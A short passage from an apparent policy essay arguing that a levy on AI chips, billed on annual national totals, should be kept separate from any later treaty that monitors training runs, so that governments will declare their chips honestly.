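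A levy could still help a later treaty, because both need a registry of chips and inspectors with a right of entry. But combining them from the start could damage the levy. A government that might declare its chips honestly when only an $88 million bill is at stake could refuse if its rivals could use the same declaration to learn which data centres to watch. The safer course is to bill on annual national totals and leave any monitoring of training runs to a separate agreement, with its own inspectors and rules on who sees the data.
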